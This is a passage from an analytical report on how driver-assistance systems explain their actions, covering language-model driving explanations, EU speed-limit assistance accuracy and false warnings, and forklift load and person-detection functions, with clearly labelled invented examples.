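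The fixed rules raised the score by 2.4 points. Jain and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the facts were responsible. Facts from a different scene scored 3.5 points lower. The stricter control switched to the planner's next-best path in the same cases without consulting any facts, because a planner that makes many mistakes may benefit from almost any interruption. The rules beat this control by 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so the content of the facts may have contributed nothing. With exact facts, the advantage was 3.6 points and statistically clear.

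The language model's facts were often wrong. It missed about a third of the red lights in real images, and it reported that the road was clear in a fifth of the real scenes where the car had to stop. Further training made several kinds of fact more accurate, but the gain from the rules fell from 2.4 to 1.2 points. Two additions that did not use the facts, a better way of scoring paths and a memory of the previous plan, raised the score from 41.2 to 51.8.

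The fixed rules allow faithful explanations, because whenever they change the path, the software can name the fact responsible. But the simulator confirmed that fact in only 40% of the 1,221 cases in which the rules changed the path. A driver would therefore have been told the true cause of each intervention, but more often than not that cause would have been a doubtful fact.

The study covers one planner, one family of language models and one simulator, and the language model prepared its facts in advance instead of during a drive. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that their trained networks were weak, since all scored below the unmodified planner. A better network might well use the same facts effectively.

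### Trust earned by good advice

A fluent explanation can impress a driver even if it has no connection with how the car drives. Feng (2026) argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that plausible wording can change people's confidence in a car without changing its competence. If the same voice recommends a route, explains why the car braked and offers to take over in a traffic jam, the driver may no longer treat these as separate abilities, and may trust the car's driving because its advice was good.

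Suppose a car's assistant has found a free charging point every week for six months. The driver may let the lane keeping continue through roadworks partly because they see the car as a single system that has always been right. But the charging information came from a server, while lane keeping depends on cameras and a planner, so the good charging advice is no evidence of how well those will work.

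Feng presents this as a possibility to investigate, and notes that drivers might instead value the advice but refuse to hand over a difficult manoeuvre. Kaufman's results give some indirect support for a carry-over, since wrong explanations lowered people's opinion of unchanged driving. Good explanations may likewise make bad driving look better, but this more dangerous effect is untested because Kaufman's car always drove well.

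An experiment could settle much of this by varying the quality of the advice and the quality of the driving separately, with the same voice for both. It would have to record when drivers hand over control, how closely they watch the road and whether they intervene, not only their ratings. Feng also warns that a good conversation after a driving failure could restore the driver's acceptance before anybody has fixed the fault. The driver would then rely on the system too much, an effect researchers have measured much more directly with AI advice outside vehicles.

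### Uses for an imperfect reason

A written reason can still be useful to engineers. They can replay a recording, change the reason or remove an object from the images, and see what happens. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object mentioned in a model's reason, the new reason no longer mentioned it. The text therefore reflects what is in front of the car, even where its link to the path is weak. If the reason mentions a cyclist and the path runs straight through one, the engineer at least knows that the software detected the cyclist.

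*Drive the Thoughts* proposes to look for such conflicts while the car is moving, by comparing the stated reason with the planned path. This could catch a car that announces a stop but plans to keep driving, though it can't detect a reason that fits the path but had no part in choosing it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) proposes rewarding a driving model during training for faithful reasons as well as accurate paths. However, a judge given only the text and the path may reward plausible reasons even when they are unfaithful.

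Engineers can also examine a planner's internal signals instead of reading its explanations. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, separated one planner's signals into recognisable concepts and suppressed those associated with mistakes. The planner then did better on measures such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights, without retraining. This is good evidence that knowing the real causes of a decision helps to correct it, and a reason to prefer such methods to a language model's account when the two disagree.

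Passengers may be content with less accurate explanations. In the Oxford study, a ride with one wrong explanation in 22 was no more stressful than a ride with vague ones, and some passengers were reassured that the car had noticed an obstacle, even if it misidentified it. An unfaithful reason that is true about the road does passengers little harm as long as they have no decision to make. But a driver will use the same reason to predict when the car will brake next, and the prediction will be wrong.

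A carmaker could avoid part of the problem through wording. "Pedestrian ahead" only reports what the software has detected, while "Braking because of a pedestrian" also gives a cause. The display should leave out the "because" unless tests have shown that the car's path depends on the stated reason.

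## Speed-limit assistance that contradicts the driver

Intelligent speed assistance shows the driver the speed limit and reacts when the car exceeds it. Its warnings can come several times in one journey, whereas a driver may go months without an automatic emergency stop. The EU has required the system on new types of car since July 2022 and on all new cars since July 2024.

A driver who gets a warning may think the limit is higher than the car indicates. An explanation can settle that disagreement, but it will rarely persuade a driver who knows the limit and wants to drive faster anyway.

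### Reading signs and looking up the road

Most systems combine a camera that reads road signs with a digital map that stores the limit for each road. The camera can detect a temporary limit at roadworks that isn't on the map. The map can supply limits that no sign gives as a number, such as the default limit in a town. When the camera and map give different limits, the software has to select one.

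The camera can read a sign that applies to another road. Which?, a UK consumer organisation, lists signs on parallel roads, unofficial signs and digital signs among the causes of wrong limits. The map may correct such an error, but not if the roads are too close together for satellite positioning to show which one the car is on.

Some limits apply only at certain times. A camera may read the "30" outside a school but not the small plate underneath that restricts it to school hours. National limits can also vary with the time of day, the weather or whether the vehicle is towing a trailer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules, allows the system to assume the most common condition in those cases.

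Maps also go out of date. Manufacturers must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. If a village lowers its limit just after an update, the map can be wrong for almost a year, or longer if the owner doesn't install the next one.

### From a flashing sign to the brakes

The regulation lets manufacturers choose between a warning and an intervention.

| Feedback when the car exceeds the limit | When it starts | How long it may last |
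|---|---|---|
| Flashing sign, then a sound | Flash within 1.5 s, sound after 3 to 6 s | Sound: 5 s |
| Flashing sign, then a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal | Flash within 1.5 s, pedal after 3 to 6 s | Pedal: 12 s |
| Stiffer accelerator pedal alone | Within 1.5 s | 20 s |
| Automatic speed control | Within 1.5 s | Until the driver overrides it |

The delay before the sound depends on how far the car is over the limit. At 52 km/h in a 50 zone, the driver has six seconds to slow down. At 30% or more over the limit, the delay is three seconds. This is sensible if the car has the right limit. But if it reads a side road's 30 sign, a driver correctly doing 50 is 67% over the supposed limit and hears the sound after three seconds. The worst misreadings therefore leave the driver the least time to notice the mistake before the sound starts.

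Automatic speed control may brake a car at up to 3 m/s², close to the 3.4 m/s² calculated earlier for a typical phantom-braking complaint. A misread sign can therefore feel much like phantom braking, except that the driver can see the supposed limit on the display. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder.

Manufacturers may use a spoken why-message such as "Limit 30" instead of a beep. The driver can switch the system off, but it must come back on each time the car starts.

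### When half of all warnings are false

To gain approval, a system must show the correct limit on at least 90% of the total test distance, and on at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road: urban roads, other ordinary roads and motorways. If a test covered equal distances on all three, a system could be wrong on a fifth of the urban distance and still pass, as long as it was right on 95% of the distance on each of the other two. The requirement applies only to undamaged, uncovered signs in clear view for at least a second, in good weather and without blinding sun.

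An invented example shows what 90% accuracy can mean for the driver. A car reads the limit correctly on 90% of the distance, too low on 5% and too high on 5%. Its driver exceeds the true limit on 5% of the distance and otherwise drives exactly at the limit. In this example, misreadings are equally likely whether or not the driver is speeding, and a too-high reading always hides the speeding.

The car gives a true warning when the driver is speeding and its speed-limit reading isn't too high, which is 5% × 95% = 4.75% of the distance. It gives a false warning when the driver is not speeding but the reading is too low, which is 95% × 5% = 4.75%. Half of all warnings, measured by distance, are false, although it reads the limit correctly 90% of the time.

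More generally, if $s$ is the share of the distance on which the driver is speeding, $l$ the share on which the reading is too low and $h$ the share on which it is too high, the false share of warnings is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,l}{(1-s)\,l + s\,(1-h)}$$

The result depends heavily on the driver.

| Invented case | True warnings (% of distance) | False warnings (% of distance) | Share of warnings that are false |
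|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, driver speeds on 5% | 4.75 | 4.75 | 50% |
| 90% accurate, driver speeds on 1% | 0.95 | 4.95 | 84% |
| 90% accurate, driver speeds on 20% | 19.00 | 4.00 | 17% |
| 98% accurate, driver speeds on 5% | 4.95 | 0.95 | 16% |

Drivers who rarely speed have the most reason to think the system is useless, because most of the warnings they get are false. Drivers who often speed get mostly true warnings but may not want them. The example exaggerates the problem for people who drive well below the limit, because a slightly low reading of the limit won't trigger a warning for them.

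### Three cars on British roads

Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* reports the results of a 2026 test in which Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars for just over 4,500 miles. Thatcham measured accuracy as the share of the distance for which the car displayed the correct limit, which is the EU's measure, and as the share of changes in the limit that the car displayed correctly.

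| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The two measures differ because a long stretch of motorway adds a lot of correct distance but few changes of limit. Suppose the limit changes 20 times in 100 km, and the car shows the wrong limit for 1.7 km after five of those changes. It is right for 91.5% of the distance and would pass the EU's test, but it is wrong at a quarter of the changes. Drivers probably notice the changes more, because that is when they look for a sign and when a new warning is most likely.

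The size of the error matters too. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that when the Tesla was wrong, it was usually out by 10 mph, while the BMW was out by much more. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, all three cars displayed limits that don't exist in the UK, including 5, 15 and 100 mph. A driver can dismiss "100" at once, but a 30 in a 40 zone is much harder to recognise as a mistake. If adaptive cruise control follows the displayed limit, though, even an absurd number can make the car brake or accelerate sharply. These errors are hard to excuse because software could reject numbers that no British sign carries.

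Three cars are a small sample, though Autocar reports that Thatcham estimates the systems in these cars represent 10% of those in new cars. The accuracy figures also combine readings that are too low with readings that are too high, but only the low ones cause false warnings.

### Why drivers switch it off

Al-Ani blames these errors for drivers switching the system off. The January 2025 Which? survey of 1,561 UK car owners only partly supports him. Among people with speed assistance, 46% switched it off at least some of the time, compared with 42% for lane keeping and 34% for emergency braking. Most of those who switched off speed assistance said they didn't need it, while half of those who switched off lane keeping called it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

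A driver who says "I don't need it" may already know the limit, may not want to keep to it, or may have had so many false warnings that the true ones seem worthless. Better accuracy would help only in the last case. Errors clearly matter to some drivers, such as a 75-year-old who told Which? that her car had shown a limit of 80 in a 30 mph zone.

Drivers can dislike the warnings and still value the technology. Autocar's *The end of bings and bongs?* cites a survey for Thatcham in which 82% of UK drivers felt safer with driver assistance, while almost a quarter found it distracting, irritating or intrusive. Delacroix (2026), in *Euro NCAP modifie sa notation pour limiter les alertes sonores*, writes that most drivers switch the alerts off when they start the car, but he gives no figure, and his claim is stronger than the Which? survey supports. He also describes a button on Renault and Dacia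 cars that restores the driver's preferred settings, which makes it much easier to switch off the warnings on every journey.

None of this shows whether speed assistance makes people drive more slowly. According to Autocar, The Road Safety Trust, a charity, believes it helps drivers keep to the limit. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* (2021) refers to "huge potential safety benefits", but those benefits depend on which drivers leave the system on.

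In another invented case, half of all drivers speed on 2% of the distance they drive and the other half on 18%, and the system halves speeding whenever it is on. The average falls from 10% to 5% if everyone uses the system, but only to 9.5% if the second group switches it off. A trial that requires every participant to leave the system on would therefore greatly overestimate its effect on ordinary traffic.

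Records from cars are better evidence than surveys. The regulation requires manufacturers to report the share of time or distance that drivers have the system on, and the share for which they keep to the displayed limit or override it. The authorities had to pass combined figures to the Commission in July 2024 and at least every six months for the next two years. These data can show what drivers do, but not how fast they would have driven without the system or whether they were right to override it.

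### Euro NCAP turns against the beeps

Euro NCAP, which awards new cars in Europe their safety stars, helped cause the flood of warnings. Delacroix reports that the organisation now concedes its old scoring rewarded cars for having alerts without enough regard for whether they were relevant. *Trop de bips dans votre voiture neuve ?* (Baut, 2026) makes the same criticism.

In November 2026 Euro NCAP's director of strategic development, Matthew Avery, told *Le Figaro* that the organisation's mission was to eliminate the beeps. From 2029 it plans to consider how frequent and relevant warnings are and to mark down intrusive cars. Avery compared switching off assistance with switching off an airbag or a seat belt. *Euro NCAP vyhlásil válku otravným asistenčním systémům, které sám vyžadoval*, a hostile Czech commentary by Miler, replies that a seat belt doesn't strangle its wearer whenever the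 car crosses a white line. The objection is fair, because people tolerate airbags that almost never go off without a reason, and speed assistance is nowhere near that standard.

Euro NCAP's current scoring already covers part of the problem. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) assigns speed assistance 20 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance.

| Part of speed assistance | Maximum points |
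|---|---|
| Accuracy of the displayed limit | 4 |
| Conditional, unsigned and changing limits | 3 |
| Warnings of local hazards | 3 |
| Updates of speed-limit data | 2 |
| Using the limit to control speed | 8 |

Testers drive at least 2,000 km through three to five countries. A car earns two points if it displays the correct limit on more than 80% of the distance and two more for its accuracy at individual events, where the threshold appears to be 70% (the protocol writes it as "80 -10%"). Any change in the displayed limit counts as an event, so a sign misread from a side road is an error even though the true limit hasn't changed.

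This is a better test than distance alone, but a car that is right at 75% of events earns the same two points as one right at 99%. Accuracy earns at most four points and speed control eight, so a manufacturer can still score well with a system that often wrongly contradicts the driver. The points for updates are a clearer improvement on the legal minimum. A car earns one point for receiving new data at least quarterly and two for streaming it continuously.

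### When the car follows the limit itself

Some driver assistance systems steer and control speed together for long stretches. Paragraph 5.3.7.4 of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires cars with these systems to continuously display the speed limit they have determined. When that limit changes, the car must alert the driver with at least a sound or a vibration, which the driver may turn off permanently. The car must also show a visual signal when it exceeds the limit.

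If the new limit is lower than the maximum speed currently set, the system must adopt it. The car will therefore also slow down if it misreads a sign as showing a lower limit, although the driver must be able to control the change. Manufacturers may let drivers confirm or reject a new limit before the car acts on it. This seems particularly useful for a surprising drop, since the driver can look for a sign before the car slows down. The paragraph requires only that the system "shall aim to determine" the limit for the current lane, and it sets no minimum accuracy.

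The driver can't set a standing offset, such as 5 km/h over the limit. A driver who disagrees with a correctly detected limit has to override the system each time.

### Showing the source or giving fewer warnings

If a car slows down and the display changes from 50 to 30, the new number is already a why-message. The driver can't tell from it whether the limit came from a sign or from the map, and neither regulation requires the car to show the source. The table gives invented examples of what showing the source could add.

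| Cause of the error | Number alone | Number with its source | What the driver can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign for a side road | "30" | "30, from sign" | Whether the last sign faced this road |
| Limit for school hours only | "30" | "30, school hours" | The time |
| Old map | "50" | "50, map from March 2025" | Whether there is a newer sign |

The existing rules come closest to this when they deal with uncertainty. If a car has no reliable speed limit and shows an assumed one, the EU regulation requires a question mark beside it. Euro NCAP requires a car to indicate that a conditional limit exists when it can't work out whether that limit applies. Both indications help the driver decide whether to believe the displayed limit.

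For audible speed-limit warnings, reducing errors matters more than improving explanations. A driver who understands that the car has again read the slip road's sign still has to listen to the false warning, and after the tenth time the explanation itself may be irritating.

Checking the camera and the map against each other could greatly reduce false warnings. Suppose that each has the error rates from the first invented example, that their errors are independent, and that the car beeps only when both indicate speeding. True warnings then fall slightly, from 4.75% of the distance to 4.51%, while false ones fall from 4.75% to 0.24%, so that one warning in twenty is false instead of one in two.

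Real errors aren't independent, and at new roadworks the map would suppress a correct warning. The regulation also largely rules out this approach, because it requires a warning whenever the driver exceeds the limit the car has determined. A manufacturer could still use gentler feedback when the sources disagree, such as the stiffer pedal without a sound.

Showing the source of the limit is more useful when the car controls its own speed. A driver who sees "30, from sign" and knows the sign was on the slip road can press the accelerator straight away and expect the same mistake at that junction next time.

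## Forklifts that slow, stop or refuse a load

A forklift operator often has less choice than a car driver, who can ignore a false speed warning or press the accelerator harder. Linde Material Handling's product overview, *Assistance systems*, describes a pallet stacker that blocks its lifting function if the load is too heavy, so the pallet stays on the floor even if the operator keeps pulling the lever.

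Forklifts are a type of industrial truck, as are pallet stackers and reach trucks, which serve high racks. The table lists the main assistance functions, with an invented example of how each could surprise an operator.

| Function | Response | What triggers it | Possible surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that recognises people | Warning or braking | Learned vision | The truck stops for a jacket on a hook |
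| Reversing radar | Warning, then braking | An object behind the truck | It stops for a rack post that the operator was going to miss |
| Slow zones | Speed limit | A marker or wire in the floor | It crawls through an empty aisle |
| Bend assistance | Speed limit | Entering a bend | It slows in a bend that the operator has always taken faster |
| Raised-mast limit | Speed limit | Mast height | It won't exceed 6 km/h with nothing on the forks |
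| Load limit | Warning or blocked lift | The load's weight, sometimes also its position | It refuses a load below its rated capacity |

Only the camera in this table needs a vision model trained on example images. The other functions can follow fixed rules, so their software can easily give a faithful explanation by reporting the rule and the measurement that triggered it. The camera's software can correctly report that it braked because it detected a person, but it has no written rule that explains why it classified a jacket as a person.

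Even fixed rules can be hard to guess. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2025), a draft revision of the international safety standard, limits reach trucks, loaded or empty, to 6 km/h once the raised part of the mast is more than 400 mm above its lowered height. According to Technische Logistik's *Auf Nummer sicher gehen* (2020), Linde's Load Assist reduces the lifting speed and forward tilt when the load exceeds half the rated load. An operator who lifts 900 kg and then 1,100 kg with a truck rated for 2,000 kg could easily think the hydraulics are failing.

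Other rules stop the truck from moving off. Under the ISO draft, an operator who gets off and sits down again must reset or reactivate a control before the truck will drive. *Personen-/Objektdetektion, Warnung in Gefahrenbereichen* (2026), a German guide to collision protection from Netzwerk Baumaschinen NRMM CV, mentions trucks that unlock only after the operator completes a pre-shift check on a smartphone. "Complete daily check to start" is enough explanation there, because it also tells the operator what to do.

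### Why a 2,000 kg truck can refuse 1,800 kg

Suppose a forklift rated for 2,000 kg will not lift an 1,800 kg crate. An operator who knows only the rating would conclude that the weight sensor is wrong.

But a forklift carries its load ahead of the front axle. The farther forward the load's centre of gravity is, the more it tips the truck. The rating therefore applies only at a stated load centre, the horizontal distance from the fork face (the upright front of the forks) to the load's centre of gravity. On this invented truck the rating applies at 500 mm, and the fork face is 400 mm ahead of the front axle. If the truck can withstand the same tipping moment at every distance, the limit in kilograms for a load centre of $c$ millimetres is

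$$Q(c) = 2000 \times \frac{400 + 500}{400 + c}$$

| Load centre | Limit | Can it lift 1,800 kg? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 mm | 2,000 kg | Yes |
| 600 mm | 1,800 kg | Just |
| 700 mm | 1,636 kg | No |
| 800 mm | 1,500 kg | No |

The crate's centre of gravity is 700 mm from the fork face, so the crate is 164 kg too heavy. This message would settle the argument:

"Load 1,800 kg. Limit 1,630 kg: load centre 700 mm, not 500 mm."

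The message is contrastive, and it rounds the limit down because 1,640 kg would be slightly too much. A message that read only "Overload" would seem to contradict the capacity on the truck's plate, and the operator might try again.

The right remedy depends on why the load centre is so far out. If the crate is 1,000 mm deep and evenly packed, the forks have probably stopped 200 mm short, and driving them fully in will bring the load centre to 500 mm. If the crate is 1,400 mm deep and already touches the fork face, the operator has to split the load or fetch a bigger truck. A sensor may not be able to distinguish these cases, but the operator can see whether there is a gap, so the message can leave the choice of remedy to the operator.

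The numbers also help when the truck has measured a load incorrectly. If the delivery note gives 1,450 kg, or an evenly packed crate 1,000 mm deep is touching the fork face, the operator has good reason to suspect a sensor. They should then report the truck, because a faulty sensor may also let it lift a load that is too heavy.

A load can be too heavy even if the truck lifts it. A system that only compares weight with the truck's rating would accept a crate within that rating even if its load centre were too far forward. Linde advertises that its Safety Pilot displays both the weight and the load centre distance, and warns the operator when the truck's state becomes critical. An operator who moves between trucks needs to know what each one measures.

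The ISO draft distinguishes a truck's rated capacity from its actual capacity, which also depends on the lift height, the mast and any attachments. A safety card from Jedermann tells German operators to use the actual capacity in the table on the capacity plate. Trained operators should therefore already know the principle, but a display saves them from estimating the load centre by eye and looking up the limit under time pressure.

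### People behind the truck

Person detection addresses a more common danger. DGUV's *Arbeitsunfallgeschehen 2024* (2025), the statistics of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports 18,035 accidents with industrial trucks in 2024 that killed someone or kept them off work for at least four days. Eight people died. Nearly a third of the accidents involved unpowered hand pallet trucks. Counterbalanced forklifts, which have a heavy weight at the back, accounted for 5,924 accidents and four deaths.

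In 41% of the 18,035 accidents, the truck hit, crushed or ran over the victim. These accidents led to just over half of the 322 new injury pensions. In another 39% of accidents, the injured person was driving or guiding the truck.

Figures from other countries are harder to compare. In Great Britain, moving vehicles of all kinds kill an average of 21 people a year at work, or 16% of all fatal work injuries, according to *Protecting workers from workplace transport* (2025) by HSE, the British safety regulator. HSE says many of these accidents involve reversing. In the United States, incidents with forklifts, order pickers or platform trucks killed 84 workers in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Detailed nonfatal data starting in 2023-2024*. That is 1.7% of the 5,070 deaths in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026).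 The number was 67 in 2023, according to MHEDA's *2026 National Forklift Safety Day Statistics* (2026), but the rise could be chance because the numbers are so small.

These figures show why manufacturers design systems to monitor the area behind the truck. But they combine trucks with and without assistance systems, so they can't show how many accidents the systems prevent or how often an operator overrides a correct stop.

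Linde's Reverse Assist Camera uses AI to detect people. *Advantages and disadvantages of active and passive assistance systems* (Werner, 2026), an article published by Linde's parent company KION, explains that a site can have the system set to sound an alarm and show the person on a monitor, or to brake the truck as well. The same system can therefore only warn the driver in one warehouse but also brake the truck in another. A temporary worker who has learned at the first site that the system only warns will not expect it to brake at the second.

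A stop can also be technically correct but seem pointless, for example when the camera has detected a person standing behind a barrier or a colleague who has waved the truck through. The operator already knows the person is there, so the message "Person detected" doesn't help them get the truck moving again. "Person within 3 m, rear left" would be more useful because it shows how far the person has to move.

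If the camera has mistaken an object for a person, the quickest explanation is to show the operator the camera's picture with a box around what it detected. The operator can then compare it with the real scene, provided the picture is large enough. The German guide cites standards for monitors up to a metre away, under which the screen should measure at least seven inches and a person must appear at least 7 mm tall. At that distance, 7 mm is hardly enough to tell a person from a jacket. The guide recommends a screen of at least ten inches.

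Linde claims that the camera "reliably detects people in work and protective clothing", but gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The claim doesn't cover people in other clothing, such as a visitor in a dark coat. DGUV's *Automated driving vehicles on company premises* (2026) recommends using classic solutions where they exist and checking AI decisions for plausibility, for example against a second channel. This guidance concerns highly automated vehicles, which usually have no driver, but a second channel could also help explain a forklift's decision. Telling the operator that the camera detected a person but the radar detected nothing would give them a reason to look again before driving on.

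### Assistance systems and safety systems

*Assistenzsysteme für Flurförderzeuge*, a guideline published by the Association of German Engineers (VDI) in September 2025, sets requirements for selecting, installing and using these functions, particularly those meant to prevent collisions. It states that "Assistance systems are not safety systems." Their design does not guarantee that they will prevent an accident by themselves. The operator remains responsible for controlling the truck at all times, and the employer must include the system in its risk assessment.

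Trucks in narrow aisles, by contrast, must have a personal protection system, which VDI does class as a safety system. Linde sells one with front and rear laser scanners that slow and stop the truck when they detect a person or object within nine metres. Linde also sells an Object Warning System, which also uses front and rear laser scanners and slows and stops the truck for static objects. According to Werner, the operator can briefly override this second system by pressing a button.

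If a truck has one system that reacts to obstacles such as a protruding pallet and another that stops it to protect people, the display should first name the system that acted, as in a car with a separate emergency brake. Otherwise, an operator used to pressing a button to get past a protruding pallet might look for a way past a stop meant to protect a person.

The guideline also defines an interface that lets one manufacturer's assistance system communicate with another manufacturer's truck. This makes retrofitting easier, but if an added camera sends only a command to slow down, the truck's own display can't show the reason. The camera must send the reason with the command, or the operator has to look for it on a second screen.

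Sensors may also perform worse in some workplaces. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, lists dust, vibration, poor lighting and rearranged shelves among the difficulties. The VDI guideline doesn't cover the special requirements of cold stores, very dusty sites or foundries, and leaves manufacturers and companies to agree on the use of assistance systems there. A message such as "Rear sensor dirty" would be useful in these places because it identifies a fault the operator may be able to fix in a minute.

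### Braking with a load on the forks

A car can usually brake hard without damaging what it carries. A forklift that does so can shed its load or tip forward. Suppose the truck from the earlier example is driving forwards with 1,500 kg at a load centre of 500 mm and brakes at 2 m/s². If $h$ is the height of the load's centre of gravity in metres and $g$ is 9.81 m/s², the braking tips the truck as strongly as a stationary load of

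$$1500 \times \frac{0.9 + (2/g)\,h}{0.9} \text{ kg}$$

With the load low, at 0.8 m, the result is about 1,770 kg, still below the rating. With the load raised to 3 m, it is about 2,520 kg. The truck's own momentum, which the formula leaves out, adds to the risk of tipping. This is why operators should travel with the load low, and why the ISO draft requires that automatic speed reduction on reach trucks not create a risk of tipping.

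The load tends to slide off the forks when a truck brakes while driving forwards, but it presses against the mast when the truck brakes in reverse. Stopping for a person behind the truck is therefore less likely to dislodge the load than stopping for a person in front, although a tall stack of boxes can shift in either case.

Gentle braking can be as surprising as hard braking. An operator who sees a person ahead may expect the truck to stop abruptly, and may think the system reacted too late when it stops gradually. A message such as "Braked gently: load raised" would explain the gradual stop afterwards. It would also remind the operator why they shouldn't rely on the system to stop the truck in a very short distance.

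The stop is too short for this message. A truck reversing at 8 km/h and braking at 2 m/s² stops in 1.1 seconds, after 1.2 metres, and saying "Person behind" takes about 0.8 seconds. A tone can accompany the braking instead. Once the truck is standing still, the operator can read the reason before moving off again, whereas a car driver may have to carry on in traffic.

### Slow zones and the person who set them

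Many warehouse speed limits reflect a manager's decision rather than an immediate hazard. According to HSE's *Speed*, many workplaces use speed limits, but these are not always appropriate or enforceable, and fixed features such as humps are the best way to slow vehicles. Automatic limits can enforce a rule without building anything in the driver's path.

Logistics Matters' *Slowed to creep speed* describes a system from the supplier Transmon for a fleet of 16 pallet and reach trucks. Wire loops in the ground mark three areas where trucks and pedestrians share a path, and each truck automatically switches to a low speed when it enters one. A site can also set the system to require the operator to select high speed by hand after leaving the area.

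A new operator might understand why the truck slows at the start of the zone, especially if there is a sign. But a truck that is still crawling 50 metres after the crossing looks broken. The message that explains this is "Slow zone ended. Select high speed." A system that announced only the start of the zone would leave out what the operator is least likely to guess, which is that high speed has to be selected again.

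A speed limit can also apply to the whole site. Logistics Manager's *No need to race says Transmon* describes a device that lets a supervisor set a truck's maximum speed to match the site's rules, and an alternative that sounds an alarm and shows a visual signal. With either device, the operator may reasonably ask why the limit is 8 km/h and not 12, and only the supervisor can justify that choice, because the truck's software can show only the limit itself.

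The message "Site limit 8 km/h, pedestrian crossing" is better than "Speed limited" because it gives a reason the operator can dispute. If the company moved the crossing last month, the operator can tell the supervisor. A message that presented the limit as a technical necessity would misstate the reason for it, and the operator would complain to the technician, who can't decide whether the site still needs the rule.

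### Noise, time pressure and the hundredth trip

Forklift operators have more specific training than most car drivers. DGUV says a car licence alone doesn't qualify someone to drive a forklift, and the ISO draft defines an operator as someone with appropriate training and authorisation. An employer can therefore explain the load calculation, the slow zones and the raised-mast limit before the first shift. Carmakers can't do the same, because they can't make a buyer read the handbook.

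This training needs updating when the truck changes. Exponent warns that manufacturers may unlock new functions through software updates, and that operators may then need retraining. If an update adds bend assistance, for example, operators should learn about it before they drive the truck with a full load.

Forklifts also differ in how often the same explanation repeats. If an operator crossed a slow zone 60 times in a shift, a three-second spoken explanation each time would add up to three minutes. After the first day, a small light is probably enough, and the full message should return only when the limit or the zone has changed.

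The guide from Netzwerk Baumaschinen describes loading and unloading lorries as hectic and confusing, with people and trucks close together, blind spots and distracting noise. A spoken explanation may be inaudible there, or another operator may think it came from their truck. The operator may also be looking up at the forks or over a shoulder and not see a display beside the steering wheel, but a tone or vibration can prompt them to look at it once the truck has stopped.

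Operators who have limited reading skills or don't read the site's main language well would find a picture easier to understand than a sentence. It could show a load with "1,800" crossed out and "1,630" beside it. The numbers still need units and the load centre, so training has to teach operators to read the picture. DGUV has published recommendations on qualifying forklift drivers with impairments, including people with limited reading and writing skills.

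Unnecessary stops make productivity targets harder to meet. If an operator moves 25 pallets an hour, and a shift includes 15 false stops of 20 seconds each, the operator loses five minutes, or about two pallets. HSE advises that drivers should have enough time to do the task, and the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Forklift trucks* recommends avoiding long-term stress and taking a break of five to ten minutes every hour. An operator who has to make up the lost time has less time for the task and for breaks. The better explanation won't help much if the target is still set as though the truck never stops.

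The wording should also suit the job. According to *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of systems for factory workers, standard methods of explaining AI results by listing how much each input contributed make sense to data scientists but seldom tell factory staff what to do. In one of its examples, a system identifies chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors of fatigue. Similarly, a forklift system's confidence score of 0.83 is useful to an engineer, but the operator needs to know where the detected person is.

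### Other people who need the explanation

The person in greatest danger often can't see the truck's display. British Safety Council's *Safer trucking* cites an analysis of reported forklift accidents in Britain, 43% of which involved an impact with a third person. Of the people hit, 65% were doing unrelated tasks, 20% were co-workers and 15% were delivery drivers.

Linde's Blue Spot warns pedestrians by projecting a spot of light onto the floor in the truck's direction of travel. A Linde manager quoted by Werner says that it works very effectively and annoys nobody, though the article gives no figures. The light shows that a truck is coming, but not whether the truck has detected the pedestrian. Pedestrians can also over-rely on the assistance system, because someone who has seen a forklift stop for a colleague may assume that it will always stop. Site training should therefore explain that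 the system can miss pedestrians. Delivery drivers, who may visit only once, need the same information at the gate.

The supervisor and the technician need a record. The table shows what each person could receive after the same invented stop.

| Person | Content | When and how |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | "Person within 3 m, rear left", with the camera picture | On the display once the truck has stopped |
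| Pedestrian | The truck is reversing and may not stop | Light on the floor beforehand, and site training |
| Supervisor | Place, time, system that acted, whether the operator overrode it | In a weekly summary |
| Technician | Images, detection scores, sensor condition | In the truck's log |

A record that omits causes could do harm. If a supervisor sees only that one operator had 40 emergency stops in a week, the operator may look careless. But if 35 of those stops happened at one corner where other operators also had them, the company probably needs a mirror or a separate footpath. Operators also have more reason to report false stops if they know the supervisor will use the record to correct the system.

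### Evidence from neighbouring fields

There appear to be no published controlled studies of explanations given to forklift operators. Researchers have run experiments with factory staff who used AI advice, but these don't show what an operator does when a truck stops or refuses a load. The recommendations here are therefore based on the mechanics of the truck, the working conditions and research on other users.

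The most closely related field study, *Forklift safety, traffic engineering and intelligent transport systems* (Horberry, Larsson and colleagues, 2004), compared safety before and after a series of changes at two manufacturing sites in Victoria, Australia. Safety improved after the changes to traffic engineering. This is some support for separating people from trucks before trying to improve the messages, but the study didn't test explanations, and a before-and-after comparison at two sites can't rule out other causes.

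*Incorporating Worker Awareness in the Generation of Hazard Proximity Warnings* reports a virtual experiment in construction, in which accounting for whether workers were already aware of a hazard reduced unnecessary alarms. A forklift could similarly omit the warning if the operator has clearly looked at the pedestrian. It should still brake if a collision is close, since an operator can see someone and misjudge the distance.

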